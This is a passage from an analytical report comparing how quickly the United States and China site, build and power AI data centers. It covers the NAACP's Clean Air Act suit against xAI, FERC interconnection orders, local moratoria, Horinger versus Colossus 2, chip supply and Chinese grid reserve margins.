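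The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. The complaint covers 27 turbines that xAI installed between August and December 2025. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that they could generate at least 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice helps represent the NAACP, so its page gives only one side, but xAI's main defense was about the law and its reliance on the regulator's advice.

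In June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and have it dismissed, calling the data center a matter of "paramount national security". Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's head of AI supported the request. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join but refused to dismiss the case. She held that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments choose not to enforce the law (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

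On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's advice to xAI does not bind the court. The company has lost one of its main defenses, but she has not yet decided whether it broke the law.

Even if the NAACP wins, xAI may think the turbines were worth it. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day for each violation. If the court counted all 27 turbines as separate violations for a full year, the total would be about $1.2 billion, or roughly 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the data center's cost so far. An order to shut down the turbines would hurt xAI far more. The NAACP asked for an emergency order in May, but the turbines were still running in October, and by then xAI had roughly doubled the site's computing power. In the week of the October 30 ruling, Musk announced two more data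 centers in Southaven.

The case shows that a developer can move faster than the permitting process if a state regulator is willing to help. Other companies may find this hard to copy, because few have a suitable site next to a more permissive jurisdiction, and the October ruling makes trailer-mounted turbines a riskier choice.

### What Washington controls

The federal government controls few of the steps between a land option and a working data center. The EPA sets air and water standards, which states mostly administer. The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for filling in wetlands. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. States regulate retail sales and approve most power plants, while local governments control land use. A data center on dry private land may not need any major federal permit.

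President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, mostly works within these limits. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and much of the energy infrastructure that serves them. The order directed agencies to look for ways to exempt these projects from federal environmental reviews, and to presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger such a review. It also directed the EPA to change its rules to speed up permits, and the Commerce Department to offer financial support such as loans and grants. The order can help a project that crosses wetlands or needs a pipeline, but it cannot require a county to rezone land or a utility to build a substation.

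The order also directed agencies to offer federal land for data centers. The Energy Department named four sites the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. This is the closest American policy comes to a Chinese computing hub, because the government chooses the place and invites companies to build there. Local zoning also has little force on most federal land. But developers still need power, and private land offers many more sites.

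FERC could have a broader effect, because it can change how long projects wait to connect to the grid. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to set national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the transmission system. Many states considered such connections to be under their own jurisdiction. On June 18, 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centers, and ordered the operators to defend them or propose changes. One commissioner said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

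The orders fell short of what the administration wanted, but they put grid operators on what Sorg and Paullin (2026) call a "short leash" in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The Department of Energy (2026) still welcomed the orders. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that data centers that can use less electricity when the grid is short of power may benefit most.

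FERC has also been careful to respect the states' powers. In October 2026 it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

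The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible power use, rules for data centers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year study would improve on the current waits in Northern Virginia, but it wouldn't speed up the construction of new transmission lines.

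### States that court data centers and states that restrain them

Mississippi is the clearest case of a state that tries to attract data centers. It offers large tax incentives, and it exempted xAI's temporary turbines, approved the permanent ones within a few months, and defended the project in federal court. Its governor wrote to the court that the case threatened "vital state and national interests".

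In July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, began a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the first to cover a whole state. The state has used the pause to work on guidelines for later projects. New York was never a main location for very large AI data centers, so the moratorium has had less effect there than it would have had in Virginia or Texas.

Texas is a more surprising case because it has attracted some of the country's largest AI projects, including the Stargate campus in Abilene. Most of the state is also on its own grid, largely outside FERC's control. A 2025 state law already required new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay for grid studies and to reduce their use in emergencies. In the summer of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of data-center projects and a pause. Data Center Watch describes the pause as applying to grid connections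 statewide, while *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (Heatmap News, 2026) counts it as a full block on data-center permits. Either way, it delayed projects in a state where companies had expected few obstacles.

As of early September, New York and Texas were the only states with such broad pauses, according to Heatmap News. At least 15 others had moratorium bills, but few had much chance of passing soon. New Hampshire seemed most likely to follow, since its Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, had said she wanted a moratorium. The state has almost no data centers, so Ayotte would give up little. A pause in Arizona, where the attorney general supports one, would matter much more because Phoenix is a major data-center market.

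### The local backlash of 2026

Cities and counties have moved faster than states to pause new data centers. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to do so, as Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you*. Most of these moratoria are temporary and give officials time to write rules. They still hinder developers, who can lobby 50 state governments but not hundreds of local ones, each with its own rules.

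The terms of local data center moratoriums vary widely. Edmond, Oklahoma, won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Memphis, which already hosts Colossus 2, rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

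Many of these places adopted moratoriums before anyone had proposed a data center there. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November without having received an application for one. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior's moratorium has no effect on Hermantown, but the council had reason to think Superior might be next. A pause in one town can also send developers to neighboring towns, which gives those towns a reason to adopt their own.

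In 2026, voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local measures on data centers, according to figures from Ballotpedia, an election reference site, that Greenwood cites. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, in some cases by imposing restrictions and in others by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged data centers. Forty-one of the measures were on the November ballot, in eight states, as Merino (2026) reports in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*.

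The result of 46 out of 47 probably overstates how much Americans as a whole dislike data centers, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. Data Center Watch also found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. But national opinion matters less to a developer than opinion in the county where it has an option on land, and a local campaign against a data center now seems very likely to win if it gets to a vote.

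Opponents give several reasons, some stronger than others. Noise is an immediate problem for people who live near gas turbines. Southaven residents have filed a separate class action over the noise, which they say has disrupted their sleep and lowered the value of their homes. Air pollution is also a serious concern where a data center generates its own power, but much less so where it uses the grid and runs diesel generators only in emergencies. The seriousness of concerns about water depends on the cooling system and the local supply.

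Electricity bills may be the most widely shared concern, because they affect people who live far from any data center. The utility Entergy had assured its Louisiana customers that Meta would pay for roughly $20 billion in power infrastructure for a data center there. In October 2026, Entergy acknowledged that other customers could pay part of the cost, according to Harress. Entergy still expects the project to save those customers $4 billion over 20 years, but does not guarantee those savings.

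Supporters point to investment, construction work and tax revenue, and some evidence supports them. Ma reviews studies in which private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 percent in the five to six years after a county got its first large data center. Property taxes from data centers sometimes fund a large share of local budgets. But the same literature finds that electricity prices rise. It also finds that the benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties, where developers can most easily find the large plots that AI campuses need, so residents there can reasonably vote no.

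Companies and federal officials also argue that the country needs the data centers for economic and military reasons. Even if they are right, a town has little reason to host one, since it would get the same national benefit if the data center went somewhere else. Companies have more to offer when they directly address the local drawbacks. For example, SpaceX's president promised Trump that xAI would develop its own power for Colossus 2 and every later data center, as E&E News reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Developing its own power could protect other customers from higher bills, but in Southaven it also produced the noise and pollution that residents complain about.

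### Is "market-led" still the right label?

Federal action has so far affected how fast companies can build much more than where they build. Chinese planners, by contrast, name a region and then try to attract builders. In Southaven, xAI picked the site, and the federal government stepped in to defend it almost a year later. The executive order and the FERC proceeding would both help projects across much of the country without favoring one place over another. Only the offer of federal land steers companies toward particular sites.

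Siting in the US is therefore still "market-led" in the sense that companies pick the sites, but state and local governments make most of the decisions about whether a project goes ahead. In 2026 many of them began to say no, and the federal government has few ways to overrule them. A judge refused to let the Justice Department end a citizens' lawsuit, and FERC rejected a grid operator's plan partly to protect the states' authority. If the pauses spread, companies will still choose their own sites, but only from the places willing to have them, which will make welcoming states such as Mississippi more attractive to developers.

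## Which country builds AI compute faster?

The United States builds AI compute faster than China, even though many American bodies can delay or refuse a project. The size of the lead depends on whether speed is measured by the time from groundbreaking to operation, the capacity added each year, or the size of the largest site. Construction times overlap, and some Chinese sites open sooner than some American ones. But the largest American site has about 12 times the computing power of the largest known Chinese one, and the gap in yearly chip production is even wider. The American lead comes mostly from chip supply and has little to do with how each country chooses sites.

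### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI campuses in an official cluster at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest AI data center in the world. The table shows the totals at each stage of construction, taken from *Huawei Horinger* and the Colossus 2 page, both by Epoch AI.

| Stage | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
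|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| First operation | June 2025: 19,000 H100e, 42 MW | October 2025: 278,000 H100e, 239 MW |
| Second stage | May 2026: 41,000 H100e, 87 MW | April 2026: 556,000 H100e, 490 MW |
| Third stage | August 2026: 81,000 H100e, 170 MW | June 2026: 1,112,000 H100e, 946 MW |
| Next stage (projected) | December 2026: 104,000 H100e, 216 MW | February 2027: 1,824,000 H100e, 1,531 MW |

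In August 2026, Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger, so the ratio could be from 3 to 13 percent. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent.

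Colossus 2 was ahead of Horinger on the summer figures because it had 5.6 times as much IT power and got 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt. Horinger ran about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, while the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed. xAI's first cluster alone had about 110,000 Nvidia processors, nearly as many chips as all of Horinger but 3.4 times the computing power. With chips as efficient as xAI's, Horinger's 170 megawatts would have supported about 200,000 H100e, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

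xAI was also much quicker. It took less than eight months from clearing land to running its first cluster, whereas Huawei took 20 months to open its first building. Epoch AI finds that Horinger's buildings have taken about two years each, on average, from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took about 18 months. Much of the time at Horinger went by after the walls were up. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not start running until May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for equipment, chips or customers, and satellite images can't show which.

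The comparison somewhat overstates how fast the United States builds, because Colossus 2 is an extreme case. xAI started next to an existing building and powered the site with the Southaven turbines, which few other developers could do.

At least one Chinese project has moved faster than Horinger. VNET, a Chinese data-center company, cleared land for its Ulanqab campus in March 2024, opened the first building 15 months later, and reached its current 123,000 H100e in December 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, the Ulanqab campus and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. VNET's later buildings are taking about two years each, roughly twice as long as its early ones.

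### How long do other American sites take?

Epoch AI (2025) concluded that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. About 15 months after land clearing, Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power, which implies more than a gigawatt for the whole site. Epoch AI measures build time from when it sees land clearing or construction, or finds a permit for it, to the first sign that the site is drawing power or running. If it has no direct sign, it assumes that a building starts up 150 days after the roof is finished, as long as cooling and power equipment are in place.

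The quickest American project was the first Colossus, also in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024 and had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s running in August. Other American projects have been as slow as Horinger or slower. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Google's campus in Fort Wayne, Indiana, first appears in September 2024, and its first computing power is expected in December 2026. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana first appears in December 2024 and was expected to still have no computing power in December 2026. Hyperion is meant to be one of the largest sites in the world, so its late start doesn't necessarily mean construction is slow.

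Counting from groundbreaking also leaves out the wait for land, permits and a grid connection, where American developers have the most trouble. The full process can take more than four years from buying the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Comparable figures for China are hard to find. VNET announced its agreement with the Ulanqab government the same month it cleared the land, which suggests a short wait, but the talks and the energy quota presumably came earlier. China may therefore be faster than the United States at getting an ordinary project from proposal to operation, but the evidence isn't good enough to tell.

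### Record sizes and yearly additions

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt.

American sites have held all of these records. In August 2024, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100e, the same amount Horinger had two years later. VNET's Ulanqab campus is closer behind, having reached 123,000 H100e about ten months after the first Colossus reached 200,000.

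These gaps seem unlikely to close soon. VNET's campus is projected to have 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, while Epoch AI's June projections put the American record at 2 million by October 2027 and 3.5 million a month later. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

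It is harder to measure how much compute each country adds in a year because China's official totals are inconsistent, but comparing American campuses with Chinese chip production gives a rough idea. The five American sites with the most computing power in November 2026 were Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. Together they grew from about 1.2 million H100e in October 2025 to 4.9 million, an increase of 3.7 million in 13 months. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make chips totaling about 880,000 H100e in 2026. The five campuses therefore added about four times the annual output of Huawei, which is China's largest domestic supplier but not its only one.

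According to Trivium China (2026), all of Inner Mongolia's AI compute in May 2026 was comparable to that of the first Colossus campus, a single converted factory with about 276,000 H100e. The comparison holds if the official Chinese figure measures 16-bit performance.

### The spending gap

American companies also spend far more. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. Goldman Sachs projected that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027. If the ratio rose steadily, it was about eight to one in 2026. It probably overstates the difference between the countries, because it includes companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance but not the state telecom companies that build many of China's data centers.

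McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the main reason for the gap is that Chinese companies can't get enough AI chips. McGuire favors export controls and so has some reason to emphasize their effect, but the explanation is consistent with how data center costs are divided. Computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost, and a company that can't buy servers has little reason to spend the rest on an empty building.

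Weak demand is a less convincing explanation. According to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026), Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. After a launch, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers to save computing power for existing ones, Tom's Hardware reported. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

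Finance probably matters more than demand. American companies are spending nearly as much as they earn. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies have less money, but even with enough cash they could hardly have matched American spending in 2026, because there weren't enough chips to buy.

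### Would faster siting help China?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, gives almost the same figure for 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each several times as powerful as a Huawei chip. In computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's will equal 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute much of the gap to export controls, which limit both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips.

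The tightest limit at the moment is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that about 750,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory, 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

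These figures allow a rough test of whether faster siting would help. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, all of Huawei's chips for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts of IT power. Nvidia's chips, at Colossus 2's ratio, would need almost 20. Chinese builders therefore need to find about a tenth as much capacity for Huawei's chips as builders elsewhere need to find for Nvidia's. They also seem to have room to spare. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the rack space at Horinger is empty, based on reported occupancy in the surrounding area.

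Faster siting could still bring chips into use sooner. Cottier and Bye assume that four months pass between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use. If China halved that delay, it would have about 150,000 more H100e in operation at any given time, equal to two months of Huawei's production and almost twice the compute at Horinger. That would be useful, but China would gain it only once, because the yearly supply of chips would stay the same.

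Recent projects also suggest that chip supply determines how fast AI compute is built. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and the schedule depends on Huawei's production. A 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 of them would provide about 80,000 H100e. Those 160,000 chips are also about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

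In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, had switched on a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips. If the gigawatt is the power for the whole site, filling it at Horinger's ratio would take about 340,000 H100e, or almost 40 percent of Huawei's annual output. One company probably did not get that many, so the figure more likely describes the power available to the site than the computers inside it. According to the same article, China can build a gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

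Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in the hub around Beijing, shows how export controls limit computing even at a site that has power. It has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost exactly as much as Horinger, but only about 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Alibaba filled it with H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the same power would support six times as much computing.

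Chinese companies have responded by renting compute abroad, which American rules allow. They will have the equivalent of about 1 million rented H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. That is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, and Chinese planners have no say over where it is located.

Siting would matter more if China could import better chips. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. They would need nearly 4 gigawatts of IT power at the first Colossus's ratio of power per H100e, and China's ability to build quickly could then become an advantage. But China would also have to fund the purchase. At the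 first Colossus's estimated cost per H100e, the chips and buildings would cost about $140 billion. That is more than the roughly $90 billion a year that Chinese cloud companies spend, if American spending is about $700 billion a year and the ratio is eight to one.

The American government approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, but both governments then restricted them, and Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, as Tom's Hardware reported.

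H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, and Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A 950DT roughly matches an H100 on bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for inference. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further short of their advertised speed than Nvidia's do. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. These differences are small next to a 25-fold gap in output.

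### Is half of America's new capacity late?

American companies can get chips, so delays at their sites cost them much more than delays cost Chinese companies. Based on the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, an idle gigawatt of servers would waste about $500 million a month. In 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the American capacity due that year was late or canceled. They based this claim on figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy projects.

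Sightline's February figures covered the whole world, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, and 5 gigawatts were being built. Sightline put typical construction times at 12 to 18 months, so companies would have had to hurry to finish the rest that year. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, where about 12 gigawatts were due in 2026 and about 5 of those were under construction. Other outlets then described the remainder as delayed or canceled, which went well beyond the evidence, since Sightline had found only nine canceled projects in its February database.

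Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disagreed. They check satellite images and local filings for individual sites, and found that just two of the largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for themselves. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build for their own use in North America, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers rent out.

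Sightline compared construction with what developers had announced, while SemiAnalysis compared it with its own forecast, which already excluded announcements it didn't believe. CloudBurst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus with a first phase of 50 megawatts due in 2026. Some trackers recorded the full 1.2 gigawatts as 2026 capacity, so they would show most of the campus as delayed even if the first phase opened on time.

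SemiAnalysis is more credible on how much capacity will open in 2026, because a project that hasn't broken ground was never likely to open that year. But it sells these forecasts, and outsiders can't check most of the data behind them. A forecast can also stay steady while many developers miss their announced dates. Sightline counted more than a quarter of the 110 projects due worldwide in 2025 as late, which helps in judging how far to trust a developer's announcement.

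SemiAnalysis also reports serious delays. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a Stargate campus in New Mexico that would generate its own electricity from gas and start operating in late 2026. State regulators found that the turbines could exceed the pollution limits in the application, and received about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developers switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but they still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029. Epoch AI's November ranking still lists the campus as complete in 2028, with 1,750 megawatts of IT power, so at least one of these estimates is far off.

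### How much do moratoria delay?

Local moratoria have so far delayed only a small share of the data-center capacity planned in the areas they cover. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 300 moratoria covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of data-center projects but would probably delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most failed to delay projects because they did not cover the site, did not affect the permit the project still needed, or came at the wrong time.

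The article compares the 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. The 38 gigawatts is surprisingly high, since Epoch AI expected all American AI data centers to need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The figure may include other kinds of data centers or other countries. The 21 gigawatts of capacity in the areas the moratoria cover is a better comparison, and the moratoria delay about 11 percent of it.

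The estimate also excludes the pause by Texas's environmental regulator. Texas has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, so a short pause there could delay more capacity than all the local moratoria combined. The 2.3 gigawatt figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

Data Center Watch's counts are much larger. It counted $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025. If that sum includes chips, it represents about 2.6 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. If it covers only land and construction, it could represent about 8 gigawatts.

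Data Center Watch counts projects that met any kind of local opposition, including lawsuits and rejected rezonings, and values each at its announced cost. SemiAnalysis counts only capacity that a moratorium will probably delay, and leaves out projects it never expected to open on time. If a campus loses a zoning vote before it has a customer or a power contract, Data Center Watch counts its full announced cost and SemiAnalysis counts nothing. Developers may also move such a project to a friendlier county, so the country gets the data center later rather than losing it.

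SemiAnalysis made its estimate before the November ballot measures and the moratoria that followed them. Most projects due in 2027 already have their permits, so new moratoria will mainly affect those due in 2028 or later.

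## Which country can get electricity to data centers more easily?

China can get electricity to new data centers more easily than the United States, at least in most of the places where its planners want them. It has more spare generating capacity and adds more every year, and its western provinces waste wind and solar power that data centers could use. But popular accounts overstate the advantage. In *AI experts return from China stunned*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, called energy a "solved problem" in China after touring the country's AI hubs. Three months earlier, Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) had described companies having trouble finding enough power and meeting their green-energy targets.

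### How large is China's cushion?

China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). By May it already had more than the United States, the European Union, India, Russia and Japan combined, as Logan points out in *China Energy Brief*.

Installed capacity is what all those plants could produce at once in ideal conditions. The reserve margin is how far capacity exceeds peak demand, as a percentage of the peak. Neither figure shows whether a utility can supply firm power, meaning power it can promise to a particular site at every hour of the year. That depends on the nearby lines and substations, and on which plants can run when there is no wind or sun.

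David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, made the best-known claim about China's reserve margin when he told Roytburg that it had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent nationwide. He put the usual margin on American regional grids at 15 percent. Official figures allow a rough check of the Chinese figure. Chinese demand reached a record 1,560 gigawatts in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026).

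| Plants counted | Capacity (GW) | Margin over the August peak |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 4,160 | 167% |
| All except solar | 2,830 | 81% |
| All except solar and wind | 2,120 | 36% |

China therefore has a margin of 80 percent after dark only if every wind turbine is running at full power. Without wind and solar the margin is about 36 percent, and even that assumes full reservoirs and no plants down for repairs. American planners usually count only the output they expect from a plant at peak demand, so 36 percent is the fairer figure to compare with their 15 percent. On this measure China's margin is a little over twice the American one, rather than five or six times.

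China had power shortages in 2021 and 2022 despite having a large margin of spare capacity on paper. In 2021, many coal plants cut output because coal cost more than they could earn at regulated prices, and in 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. China responded by rapidly building more generating capacity, according to *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025). Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the bank expects all the world's data centers to need.

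Goldman's forecast looks reasonable. Excluding wind and solar, China's capacity exceeds its record peak demand by 560 gigawatts, or about 330 after setting aside a 15 percent reserve. This surplus is still growing. Yicai Global's *China Says Summer Power Load May Hit All-Time High Amid Hot Weather* reports that the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expected 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, including 300 gigawatts of mostly wind and solar. The remaining 100 gigawatts is twice the increase in peak demand since 2025.

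Data centers account for little of this growth so far. Internet data services used 42.5 percent more electricity in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, but that increase was only about 7 percent of the growth in national demand, based on Xinhua's figures. Charging electric vehicles added twice as much. The internet data services category probably leaves out many data centers that companies run for themselves, which would make the true share higher. CAICT has projected that China's data centers could use 400 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030. That is less than 4 percent of the 10.9 to 11 trillion that the whole country was expected to use in 2026, according to Mysteel's *China H2 power use to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026).

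### How short is the United States?

The best current estimate of the power shortfall for American data centers is Morgan Stanley's figure of 38 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, reported in August in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank's earlier *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* forecast a shortfall of about 49 gigawatts, against total data-center demand of 74 gigawatts in 2028. The 38 gigawatts is the gap before developers build their own power plants or find other ways around the grid, so the data-center capacity that goes unbuilt could be smaller.

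Any such estimate depends on how many of the proposed data centers will be built. Texas had more than 474 gigawatts of pending connection requests in August, about 90 percent of them for data centers. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) forecasts that Texas data centers will draw only 13.5 gigawatts this year. Developers will never build most of the capacity they have requested connections for, and a forecaster who assumes they will build even a tenth of it will predict a severe shortage.

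Growth in data center demand will still be hard for the American grid to absorb. EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centers use 4 to 5 percent of the country's electricity and could use 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Goldman found in late 2025 that eight of the 13 American regional grids were already at or below critical levels of spare capacity.

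The situation in 2026 has been calmer than that finding suggests. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, identified no high-risk regions for the summer, although analysts in Larson (2026), *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, called this a reprieve. Skinner (2026), *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, reports that NERC's winter assessment found that supply had improved, while demand was rising in 21 of 23 regions.

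The outlook for 2030 is worse in some places. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that, in the worst case, supply would fall short somewhere in PJM's territory, which includes Northern Virginia, on more than 13 days a year. That is over 100 times the limit PJM plans for (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). This outcome is unlikely, because PJM would probably refuse or delay new data centers first. For developers, the shortage therefore mostly means a long wait for a connection.

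### China's wasted power

Qu and colleagues offer indirect evidence, from a model rather than records of actual connections, that data centers can connect to the grid more easily in China. Their model moves data centers from crowded grids to grids with spare capacity. About 90 percent of the data center capacity it moves to China can use the public grid, because China has recently built so many power plants and power lines. In the Nordic countries, more than 60 percent would have to generate its own power.

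The most obvious source of extra power is curtailed wind and solar output, which is wasted because the grid cannot use or carry it. China wasted about 360 billion kilowatt-hours this way in the first half of 2026, or 26 percent of its potential wind and solar output, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026). That is more than two and a half times the 140 billion kilowatt-hours that Caixin Global reports all Chinese data centers used in 2024.

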